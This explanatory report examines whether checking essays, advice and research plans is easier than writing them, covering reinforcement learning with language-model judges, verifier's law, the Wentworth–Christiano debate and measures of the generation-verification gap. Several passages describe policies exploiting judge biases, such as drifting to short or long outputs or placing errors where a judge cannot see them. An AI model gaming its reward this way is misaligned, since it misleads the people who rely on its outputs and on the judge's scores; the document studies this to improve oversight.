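# Whether verification is easier than generation for writing, advice and other open-ended tasks

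## What it means for checking to be easier than writing, and why training depends on it

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns in two broad stages. It first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Its developers then train it further towards particular goals. Much of this second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The method has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer quickly, even if the answer took a long time to find. Essays, advice and research plans can't be checked this way, so the usual option is to have another language model read and grade them. The case for this rests on the old intuition that judging something is easier than making it.

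### How a score trains a model

The model being trained is called the policy, or generator. Whatever scores its outputs is called the judge, or verifier, and the number it assigns is the reward. True quality is how good an output is by the standard one cares about, and it may be impossible to observe directly.

A step of training starts with a prompt. The policy writes several outputs for it (a language model picks its words partly at random, so repeated attempts differ), and the judge scores each one. The procedure compares each score with the rest of the group's and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make better-than-average outputs more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) uses a version that compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others.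 Suppose the policy writes four answers to an algebra problem, two of them right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. For each right answer, the other three average 1/3, so the update pushes its probability up with a strength of 2/3. For each wrong answer, the other three average 2/3, so the update pushes its probability down with the same strength. If all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the problem produces no update.

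Only differences in score between outputs for the same prompt affect what the policy learns. If a judge gives every essay eight out of ten, the policy learns nothing from the scores, even if eight is a fair mark for each essay.

Many developers also add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. With that penalty in place, the policy that training would reach if it ran to perfection is

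π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(y, x) / β )

where x is the prompt, y an output, π_ref the starting model's probability of writing y, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Take two outputs that the starting model was equally likely to write. If one scores higher than the other by β, it ends up about 2.7 times as likely. With no penalty at all, the best policy is simply the one that always writes whatever scores highest. True quality appears nowhere in the formula. It can get in only through r.

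When the reward r comes from a program or an answer key, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it runs tests. Mittal and colleagues note that when the standard is something like beauty or originality, the reward has to come from human feedback, from a model that has learned to predict human preferences, or from a language model's annotations. To use a language model as a judge, the last of these options, developers give it the prompt, the output and instructions about what to look for, and it returns a score or picks the better of two outputs. The judge replaces the answer key and the rest of the procedure can stay the same, which is attractive because developers can then train on any task they can describe. But the reward is now an estimate of quality, and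 training will push the policy towards whatever outputs the judge scores highly.

An experiment in the same paper shows how closely a policy follows its reward. Mittal and colleagues trained small models on mathematics, using either a reward for right answers or a reward for outputs to which the original model already gave high probability. The second reward brought in no outside information. When rewarded for right answers, the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct finished at 66.9% on a standard set of 500 maths problems. When rewarded for probability, it scored 63.5% at the checkpoint where early stopping would have ended the run, then collapsed to 19.6%. The original model gives higher probability to short outputs, and the policy drifted towards them. With length held fixed, the final score was 60.0%. These are small models and the subject is only mathematics, but the policy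 kept following the probability reward well after it had stopped being useful.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei bases a prediction on what he calls the asymmetry of verification, meaning that for some tasks, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. A Sudoku takes a long time to fill in and almost none to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

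Wei does not think the asymmetry is universal. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and following somebody else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one's own. Other tasks can take longer to check than to do, and Wei's examples include a piece of writing and a piece of advice. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, which Wei ties to Brandolini's law, the internet adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

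Verifier's law then says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks "easy to verify" into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scalable: one can check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
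5. Continuous reward: one can rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's reason for the law is mostly that a model can learn more when the conditions hold. A developer can then run a great many updates, each carrying a lot of information. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument that November in a passage posted by Willison (2025). He said a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and get a reward for each.

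A language-model judge does well on three of the five conditions on Wei's list, for essays as well as equations: it is fast, it runs in parallel, and it can give marks out of a hundred. An answer key meets the other two conditions, which are that people agree on what a good answer is and that marks follow true quality. A language-model judge can't guarantee either of these for an essay.

"Low noise" also covers two different kinds of error. If a judge's errors are random, they tend to average out over thousands of outputs, so training is slower but still moves in the right direction. But if the judge consistently overrates long essays, the errors don't average out, and training keeps making the essays longer.

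Wei's evidence for the law is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Most AI benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also observes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have been unlikely to become popular, so the popular benchmarks nearly all test checkable tasks. Their results support the claim that AI gets good at what people can check, but provide little evidence about how it does on other tasks.

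### Three claims inside "easier"

The claim that verification is easier than generation can mean that checking takes less effort than writing, that the judge is right more often than the writer, or that choosing outputs by the judge's scores gives better results than choosing at random. All three are true for Sudoku and any other problem with a sound answer key, which may be why the phrase causes so little trouble in mathematics. Wei's examples are mostly about effort. For open-ended work, some of these claims can be true while others are false.

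A check can be quick and easy and still miss the most important problems. A visitor to the new Instagram can load the page, post a photograph and conclude within a minute that the site works, without discovering that it stores passwords unprotected or that it will fail when a million people arrive.

A judge can be right far more often than the writer and still be useless for choosing between outputs. If a policy gets 5% of very hard problems right and a judge marks every attempt wrong, the judge is correct 95% of the time. But it gives every output the same reward, so the policy has no differences in reward to learn from.

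Choosing among answers can improve accuracy even when the judge is less reliable than the policy that wrote them. Suppose the policy is right 80% of the time, and the judge classifies both right and wrong answers correctly 70% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the judge approves 56 of the 80 right ones and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. About 90% of the 62 approved answers are therefore right, compared with 80% for a random draw. The gain would vanish if the judge shared the policy's misconceptions and approved wrong answers at the same rate as right ones.

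Training depends on the claim about choosing, because the judge has to rank better outputs above worse ones among the several that the policy being trained writes for the same prompt. It must keep doing so after thousands of updates have moved the policy towards whatever the judge rewards, which requires much more than sorting one set of essays once. The cost of judging determines how much training a developer can afford, and a judge's overall accuracy can overstate or understate its usefulness for training, as the two invented judges show.

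### How the law has fared

The prediction has held up very well on checkable tasks. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. For its hardest part, Tier 4, mathematicians distilled weeks of their own research into problems that a program can grade. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5% according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, or 6.3% according to Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the results table in the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

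The two ends of that climb come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a revision in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven of the original fifty. The change is far too small to explain the rise, but it shows that expert mathematicians produced an answer key with errors even when writing questions with definite answers. Even a correct key can only be used to check the answer, not the reasoning behind it. According to henry, models had solved only three Tier 4 problems at launch, and those solutions were marked correct even though they relied on true assumptions that the models had not properly justified.

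A good check is also not enough by itself. Epoch has since added a set of 68 of the open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, restated in the formal language of the proof checker Lean. The model must write a complete proof that Lean can verify. This is probably about as clean as a check can be, yet GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the 68. Wei's law applies to tasks that are "possible to solve", and that condition matters in training. When every attempt fails, every attempt gets the same reward, so the rewards can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

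Early evidence from mathematics also suggests that AI work can pass a correctness check and still be weak in ways the check doesn't cover. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) accepted the 166-page proof as correct but found it very hard to learn from. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. First Proof (2026), a more systematic test of AI systems on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade anonymous solutions to ten problems for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. The best system got nine right, yet a third of its responses received negative average scores, which the project interprets as a sign of weak exposition.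 GPT-6 Astra on its own got seven right and cited the literature adequately in four.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. This is presented as opinion, and the study it cites is small. For that study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers outright, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers from a single point in time cannot show that a gap is growing. The reviewers also knew that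 an AI had written the papers, and stronger models than the ones tested have since come out.

The agents in the study had to send their drafts to AI reviewers as they worked, and over dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. The AI reviewers were therefore right to reject the drafts, and often right about why. But because they rejected every draft, their verdicts don't show whether they could tell a somewhat better draft from a somewhat worse one, which a training reward would have to do.

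## What a judge of an essay, advice or a plan would have to establish

The AI reviewers that rejected every draft in that study were good at finding faults. Whether that is enough to supply a reward depends on what a judge has to establish. A reader with the source open can check in a minute whether an essay misquotes it. Checking whether the essay treats the evidence fairly may take a week of reading, and two careful readers may never agree on whether it is well written. All three tasks are called "checking the essay". Anyone who plans to train a model on such a task should first write down what the judge must establish, because the standard arguments about verification concern different kinds of check.

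### What P versus NP covers

People who expect checking to be easier than writing often appeal to P versus NP, a famous question in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" if someone supplies the right evidence. In symbols, a problem belongs to NP if there is a fast checking procedure V such that

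the answer to x is "yes" ⇔ there is a short w for which V(x, w) accepts

where x is the question and w the evidence. Take the question of whether any route through 200 given cities is shorter than 10,000 kilometres. The evidence is a route, and V confirms that it visits every city and adds up the distances. Finding the route may take an enormous search. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick method of solution.

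This doesn't show whether essays are easier to check than to write, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. As the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth writes in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the theory supports the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". Route-finding is in NP because somebody could write down V, but nobody has written one down for good essays.

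Everyday choices have the same problem. In the discussion under Wentworth's later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one participant considers shopping for the fridge that best serves their own long-term values, and can't see how to write a formal test for it. Another replies that the obstacle is the lack of a precise definition, not a shortage of computing power. Some mathematical problems are well defined but very hard to check, whereas nobody has turned "the best fridge for me" into a mathematical problem. That seems right, and it applies even more to advice.

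A developer can get around this by defining V as a particular language model and prompt, and having it accept any essay it scores at nine or above. Checking is then quick, but the task has become finding a text that gets such a score from this model, and P versus NP gives no reason to think that those texts are good.

### The argument over halting programs

Wentworth also gives a counterexample to the rule that verification is easier than generation. Writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes instead of running forever, is easy. For example, it can print "hello" and stop. But verifying that a program halts is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

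Prose can also be easier to write than to check. If an essay only has to be free of factual errors, a page of facts from a school textbook is enough. Checking an arbitrary essay for errors could take weeks in an archive.

Several people who commented on Wentworth's post thought the comparison was lopsided, because the writer may pick the easiest case while the checker must handle every case. One pointed out that "generate" had changed meaning from solving a given problem to producing anything with a given property. The objection matters for training because a policy has to respond to the prompt it gets and can't always answer with textbook facts, while the judge only has to assess what the policy writes. The halting example refutes the claim that checking is always easier, but it is weak evidence about any particular task.

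Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, replied that a checker doesn't have to decide every case. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a checker given a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall" to judge it, but can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one they can't understand can send it back. In training, sending work back means giving it a low reward. A judge could mark down every factual claim that lacks a source, and the model would learn to supply sources.

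Another commenter's example shows how much this can help. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recognising that a large number is the product of two primes is very hard. If the person who made the number also supplies the two primes, anyone can check it with one multiplication. A footnote with a page number similarly makes a historical claim much easier to check.

Rejecting whatever is hard to check, though, means rejecting some true and valuable claims that have no source to cite. An essay about how the mood in an office changed after a round of layoffs may rest on what the writer noticed, and a judge that penalises unsupported claims will make the policy less likely to write it.

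Wentworth answered that verification gets hard when an adversary is looking for cases that will fool the checker, and when the claim covers every possible case. On his view, reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem; if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. In the history essay, a writer who knows which books the judge has read could put the errors elsewhere. A policy could do the same without intending to, because training favours whatever passes, and an error that the judge can't see passes as easily as a true statement.

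Christiano replied that if an error in a paper carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. Delegating work only requires a meaningful chance of catching serious problems. He granted that an attacker can hide a single flaw anywhere while a defender has to look everywhere, but proposed that AI systems write reports of flaws, which a judge then checks. Finding a security hole in a program may be extremely hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy.

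Neither Wentworth nor Christiano had much evidence on whether people can reliably confirm a flaw once someone points it out. Wentworth cited the unreliability of juries, which hear lawyers criticise each other's cases and still get verdicts wrong. Another commenter noted that juries might also go wrong because they misunderstand or ignore their instructions. Christiano cited a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, where lay readers can recognise the trick fairly quickly once they are told where it is. Christiano also observed that in software, a person who claims to have found a hole can settle the dispute by breaking in.

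Some criticisms of an essay can be settled the same way. If a critic says the author misquoted a report, the judge can check the report, but if the critic says the argument is shallow, the judge has to weigh one opinion against another. Christiano's two-step check therefore carries over much better to the parts of an essay where a critic can point to something outside it than to the rest.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, defended P versus NP with a different argument. P and NP are classes of problems, and any one problem has many possible proof systems, which are rules for what counts as evidence and how to check it. If the proof system can be chosen freely, checking never has to be harder than solving. Given any method that finds a proof when one exists and reports failure when none does, the checker can ask for no evidence and run that method itself.

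This result is sound for yes-or-no problems, and it works for a household budget, where the judge can add up the column again and compare totals. It doesn't hold when a task has many acceptable answers. A judge that can write an error-free history essay has shown that such an essay exists, but it still has to check the essay it is judging for errors. Similarly, if a judge writes its own advice about leaving a job and that advice differs from the policy's, the judge still needs a way to tell which is better.

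### Confirming a flaw and ruling flaws out

Most of this dispute turns on the difference between confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out and certifying that no serious flaw exists. For an essay x,

x has a serious flaw ⇔ there is some f that is a serious flaw in x

x has no serious flaw ⇔ every possible f fails to be a serious flaw in x

One good example of f is enough to establish the upper statement, but to establish the lower one, the judge has to search. NP has the same asymmetry. In the question about the cities, a single short route proves that one exists, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof that works in general when there isn't one.

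Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, made the best-known optimistic claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Leike wrote that "evaluation is easier than generation" and called this a very general principle that holds across many domains. In a talk two months later, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike gave the example of a language model that writes an entire codebase. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, but if another model points to a line and describes an input that makes it fail, checking that report is much easier than finding the bug.

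This is a good argument about confirming flaws. Leike said in the same talk that the assistant might not find all the problems in the code. On Leike's account, evaluation would still be easier than generation if the assistant were perfect at finding bugs, but that is a big assumption. Even a single bug report can be hard to confirm, because the proof may be a complicated test. Leike accepted that checking the test might take another assistant.

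Security researchers have long faced this problem. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024), a survey paper, compares "this system is secure" to "all swans are white", a universal claim that one black swan refutes and no number of white swans can confirm. *Testing v. informal reasoning*, a commentary on the programmer Dan Luu's website, criticizes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's much-quoted remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The remark is true of ordinary tests on large programs, but software developers still find testing very useful.

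A claim about every case can be easy to check if the cases can be listed. If an essay contains twelve quotations, a judge with the sources can compare all twelve and certify that none is wrong. Checking is hard when nobody can list the things that might be wrong, as with "Does this essay leave out any important counterargument?" or "Has this advice overlooked anything that matters to this person?"

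A judge that can confirm flaws but not their absence is still useful for training. Suppose 50 of 100 essays are sound and 50 have one serious flaw each. A judge that detects 40 of the flaws and raises no false alarms will pass 60 essays, ten of them flawed. Using its scores as a reward pushes the policy away from the flaws the judge detects. If training removes those flaws and leaves the ratio of sound essays to essays with undetected flaws unchanged, one essay in six will still be flawed. Every essay will also pass, so the policy can learn nothing more from this judge.

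How much the remaining flaws matter depends on the task. A persuasive essay with one weak paragraph is still mostly good. Advice to resign can be right about the salary, the commute and the difficult manager, but do great harm because it overlooks that the person's visa depends on the job. Wentworth generalizes this point to advanced AI, arguing that if even one property is both necessary for safety and hard to verify, the difficulty of verifying it blocks the whole plan to delegate. Christiano's standard of a meaningful chance of catching problems suits work where errors are tolerable or somebody can repair them later, which includes quite a lot of writing but excludes most advice on big, irreversible decisions.

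Judges that look only for flaws also have a bias. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), notes that anyone can point out a weakness in airport security, but it is very difficult to show that a measure is unnecessary, so measures tend to accumulate. The agents in the research study similarly responded to their AI reviewers by adding caveat after caveat. Answering every objection can make an essay unreadable. Schneier adds that people can still compare security measures and estimate whether they are worth their cost, even if doing so is "more of an art than a science". A training judge likewise has to weigh an essay's merits against its faults, so it needs more than a list of confirmed faults.

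### Easier than writing, but still not easy

Leike's other examples in the talk are sports spectators, who can tell who is winning without being able to play, and smartphone buyers, who can work out which phone they prefer without being able to build one. Leike also listed exceptions from cryptography, such as encrypting a message, which is much easier than breaking the encryption.

In the later essay, which includes the fridge example, Wentworth interprets the shopping evidence very differently. Wentworth expects that a close look at almost any household object would reveal a flaw that its owner hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. One example is a desk and screen that force the neck into an awkward angle. The sitter adjusts without thinking and gets a sore neck hours later. Since buyers don't notice the problem in the shop, manufacturers have little reason to solve it.

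Commenters objected that they could tell whether a chair was comfortable far more easily than they could make one, and that hidden defects matter only if building a better chair is easier than noticing them. This does support the claim that verification is easier than generation, but Wentworth answered that the properties a buyer can easily check don't usually include all the ones that matter. A training reward has the same problem, because a policy responds to what the judge notices, just as manufacturers respond to what buyers notice. Even a judge that is better at judging essays than the policy is at writing them therefore has to notice enough of what matters in an essay.

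### Four kinds of gap

Part of the confusion comes from using one name for several kinds of gap between generating and verifying. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes at least three, which it calls factual, computational and aesthetic.

The factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition. A model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" correctly more often than "What is the capital of France?" Davidson and colleagues suggest that the form of the question contributes to this. Verification often means choosing between "true" and "false", while generation means producing a sequence of words, any of which can be wrong. The size of the gap also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. In Davidson and colleagues' example, a model can rule out Banana as France's capital far more easily than it can rule out London. In training, a judge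 mostly has to rule out plausible errors like London, because a capable policy rarely produces implausible ones like Banana.

The computational gap is that checking a solution to a problem such as Sudoku or route-finding takes less computation than finding one. Davidson and colleagues trace this gap to P versus NP and call generation "provably harder" for many problems. That overstates the case, because no one has proved that P and NP differ. The gap does exist in practice, though, and it appears in open-ended work whenever part of the work has a definite answer, such as the sample size a study needs.

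Davidson and colleagues illustrate the aesthetic gap with Shakespeare, whose brilliance people can recognise without being able to explain it, let alone match it. They also cite work in which language models preferred the outputs of stronger models to their own. This is weak evidence for using a judge of style in training. Most readers know Shakespeare's reputation before they read him, and telling a much stronger writer from a weaker one is far easier than ranking eight essays by the same policy. Davidson and colleagues also say that aesthetic outputs are hard to measure objectively, and their own experiments deal only with facts.

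Some work, such as Wei's diet of bison and broccoli, fits none of these classes because it can be judged only by its later results. A commenter on Wentworth's essay lists technologies that looked promising until people had built and sold them, such as zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil, and says the problems sometimes took decades to appear. Leike similarly doubted that anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good.

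The outcome of advice is hard to interpret as well as slow to arrive. In chess, as Leike pointed out, nobody has to understand a strategy to see who won, and a computer can play thousands of games in a day and learn from the results. A person can leave a particular job only once, so even if they are happy a year later, nobody knows how happy they would have been had they stayed. Good advice can also turn out badly through bad luck. A developer could average out some of the luck by asking thousands of users how things went, but the answers would arrive months after the model wrote the advice, and only from the people who chose to reply.

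### Three tasks taken apart

A single task usually contains several of these problems, so sorting whole tasks into "verifiable" and "unverifiable" leaves out most of what a developer needs to know. Even one object can be easy or hard to check, depending on the question. *LLM verification* (2025), a note on the economist Tom Cunningham's website, lists whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify, and lists whether code fulfils its specification and the quality of an academic paper as hard. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) puts web search among the easy cases, since one click shows whether a link is real. Somebody still has to read the page to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

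The table below breaks down three invented tasks. The first is an essay arguing that a city should make its buses free. The second is advice for a teacher with eight months' savings who is thinking of leaving for a job at a start-up. The third is a research plan for a study of whether starting the school day later improves teenagers' grades.

| Task | Checkable now | Checkable at a cost | Matters of taste | Knowable only later |
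|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essay | It keeps to the question and the word limit; its quotations match the sources supplied | The studies it cites support its claims; it deals with the best counterarguments; it shifts the views of a sample of readers | The opening is lively; the tone suits the audience | Readers still hold the new view in a year; free buses do what the essay predicts |
| Advice on leaving a job | The sums about savings are right; it uses the facts the teacher gave | It states the notice and pension rules correctly; local schools would rehire the teacher; it covers worries the teacher hasn't mentioned | It is as blunt or gentle as the teacher would like | The start-up survives; the teacher is glad of the decision |
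| Research plan | It includes a comparison group; the budget adds up; the sample-size calculation is correct | Nobody has already done the study; schools would agree to take part; a small pilot works | The question is interesting; the design is elegant | The result holds up when others repeat the study; it changes what schools do |

Spending money on checks would help most with the essay, because a developer can measure how persuasive it is by polling readers before and after they read it. Rewarding persuasiveness alone is dangerous, since a misleading essay may persuade better than an honest one. The reward would also have to cover whether the essay presents the evidence fairly, and here again it is easier to confirm a flaw than to rule flaws out. If a critic names a large study that found no benefit from free buses, a judge can look it up and confirm that the essay ignores it, but the judge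 would have to know the literature to certify that the essay ignores nothing important.

Much of the information relevant to the advice isn't in the prompt. A judge that reads only the teacher's message and the reply can't tell whether the reply missed something the teacher left out, though it can reward a reply that asks for missing details. The teacher's own values determine how much security to give up for more interesting work, so a judge that rewards its own preference for security or adventure isn't assessing whether the advice suits the teacher.

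The research plan has more items in the "checkable now" column than people might expect, and they matter, because a study without a comparison group, for example, is close to worthless. But a plan can pass all of these checks even if its question is one that nobody needs answered. A search for earlier studies takes some work but would catch one common case, where the question has already been answered. The value of a new question belongs mostly in the last column.

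The columns also shift as the policy improves. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, gave twelve models from across three years the same task of reproducing a piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. With strong models, a check can stop being useful because every essay passes it. Comparing quotations with their sources separates better essays from worse ones very well when a weak policy invents half its quotations. Once every essay in the batch quotes accurately, they all get the same mark, and the policy has to learn anything further from the harder columns.

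## How to measure the gap between generating and verifying

A developer can find out whether a judge separates a policy's better essays from its worse ones before doing any training. The test needs a set of prompts and a measure of true quality that doesn't depend on the judge, such as an answer key or careful human readers. It has four steps:

1. Draw several outputs from the policy for each prompt.
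2. Have the judge score every output.
3. Keep the outputs that score highest, or give them more weight.
4. Compare the average true quality of the selected outputs with the average over everything the policy wrote.

The difference in step 4 is the generation-verification gap. A positive gap means that selecting outputs by the judge's scores gives better results than selecting at random. A gap of zero means that it does no better, and a negative gap means that the judge tends to give worse outputs higher scores.

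### The formulas

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the policy, g is the judge, and J(f) is the average true quality of the policy's outputs over all the prompts. The judge gives output y for prompt x the score u_g(x, y), and w is a rule that turns scores into weights. The expression f[w(u_g)] stands for the policy after reweighting, in which each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its weight:

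f[w(u_g)](y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(u_g(x, y))

Different choices of w describe different ways of using a judge. If w is 1 for scores at or above a threshold and 0 otherwise, the judge acts as a filter. If w is exp(u_g / β), the result is the ideal end point of training with a drift penalty. The gap then equals the true quality that such training would add, provided the judge stays the same. But a developer can only estimate the gap from a limited number of samples, and the estimate gives little information about outputs that the policy almost never writes at the start but may write often later.

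For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between weight and true quality (a measure of how much the two rise and fall together) divided by the average weight. It is therefore zero if all the scores are the same or all the outputs are equally good.

A policy that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one percentage point, and its few remaining mistakes are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room left for it:

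gap_rel(f, g) = average over x of [ (q_after(x) − q_before(x)) / (U_max − q_before(x)) ]

For each prompt x, q_before(x) is the average true quality of the policy's outputs, q_after(x) is the average after reweighting, and U_max is the highest possible quality. A relative gap of 0.5 means reweighting moves quality, on average, halfway from q_before(x) to U_max. The formula takes the ratio for each prompt and then averages, so the result can differ slightly from the overall gap divided by the overall room for improvement.

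### An example with right and wrong answers

Suppose a policy gets 40% of its answers right, and a judge passes 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 32 of the 40 right ones and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 56 that pass, 32 are right, or 57.1%. The gap is 17.1 percentage points, and the relative gap is 17.1/60, or about 0.29. If the judge passed 80% of both kinds, 32 of the 80 passing answers would be right, which is still 40%, so the gap would be zero.

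The judge in the first case classifies 68 of the 100 answers correctly. A much stricter judge that passes only eight of the right answers and none of the wrong ones also classifies 68 correctly, but its gap is 60 points because every answer it passes is right. However, the policy has to write about twelve answers for each one that the strict judge passes, compared with fewer than two for the first judge.

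In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this quantity "verifier gain" and define it as the share of passed answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. To test how well it predicts real improvement, they paired each of twelve models as problem-solver with each of the twelve as judge. The solver kept trying until the judge passed an answer, up to ten attempts. The predicted gains tracked the actual gains, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

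The calculation can still go wrong if it pools answers to different questions. Suppose the policy always solves 40 of 100 questions and never solves the other 60. With the pass rates from the first case, 57% of the passed answers are correct, because the judge passes answers to the easy questions more often. But the answers to any one question are either all correct or all incorrect, so the judge can't pick a better one. The real gap is zero, and training on the judge's scores would not make the policy more accurate. A developer has to sample several answers to each question and make the comparison within each question.

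### An example with graded quality

Essays are better or worse, not right or wrong, so developers often test a judge on pairs and record how often it prefers the better one. Turning this rate of agreement, A, into a gap requires an assumption about how scores relate to quality. A convenient one is that, among the policy's outputs for a prompt, true quality and the judge's score are jointly normal: both follow bell curves, and a straight line describes how one depends on the other. If their correlation is ρ, then

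A = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which gives ρ = sin(π(A − 0.5))

If scores are normally distributed and the judge chooses the best of eight outputs, the chosen output will score, on average, about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Its true quality will be, on average, about 1.42 × ρ standard deviations above the mean.

| How often the judge prefers the better output | Correlation with true quality | Gain from best-of-8 (standard deviations) | Gain from best-of-64 (standard deviations) |
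|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.66 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.35 | 2.23 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.42 | 2.34 |

A judge that picks the better output in 60% of pairs captures nearly a third of the gain available from eight outputs. Raising its accuracy to 75% more than doubles the gain. Drawing more outputs is a poor substitute for a better judge, because the 60% judge would have to choose from about a thousand outputs to match the 75% judge choosing from eight.

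A standard deviation here means the spread in quality among one policy's outputs for one prompt, so a gain of one standard deviation can be small. If nearly all of a policy's essays on a topic deserve between six and seven out of ten, the gain is a fraction of a point.

A developer without a trustworthy marking scale can still run the test by asking readers to compare the judge's pick from eight outputs with a fresh output, without telling them which is which. Under the same assumption, a 60% judge's pick would win about 62% of these comparisons, and a 75% judge's pick about 78%. Even a perfect judge's pick would win only 89%, because the fresh output is sometimes better than all eight. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a similar definition to look for a gap in fiction writing, comparing a model's own pick from several outputs with a single output.

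Measuring the gain from best-of-N directly is safer, where possible, than inferring it from pairs. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted single faults in the reports and working logs of AI research agents, then checked whether judges scored the original above the altered version. Accuracy fell when a judge had to score the original above four to seven altered versions instead of one. Some fall is inevitable, because each extra version is another chance to make a mistake. But accuracy fell more for the long working logs than for the finished reports, so agreement on pairs may be a worse guide to that gain for some kinds of material than for others.

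### The first measurements

Song and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 that are now far behind the best. They mostly used base models, which are trained only to predict text, so that earlier training on a model's own judgments couldn't distort the results. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. They tried several ways of judging. In one, they measured the probability that the model would label an answer "Correct". In another, the model wrote a short justification followed by a score from one to ten.

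The main result is that the relative gap grows with the computing power used in pre-training, the first stage of a model's learning. In the Qwen-1.5 family, the smallest model got 11% of a set of grade-school maths problems right, and selecting its answers by its own one-to-ten scores made no difference. The largest got 75% right, with a gap of 2.5 percentage points and a relative gap of 15%.

The trend is less smooth than Song and colleagues suggest when they call it monotonic. With one-to-ten scores, for example, the seven-billion-parameter model had a smaller relative gap than the four-billion one. The trend also disappears if one measures the gap in percentage points. Between the four-billion model and the largest, 72-billion model, the gap grew only from 2.1 to 2.5 points, while the share of wrong answers fell from 50% to 25%. Selection therefore removed a larger share of the largest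 model's mistakes, but it added about as many right answers per hundred as it did for the four-billion model. Two of the three families of chat or instruction-tuned models they tested didn't show the trend at all.

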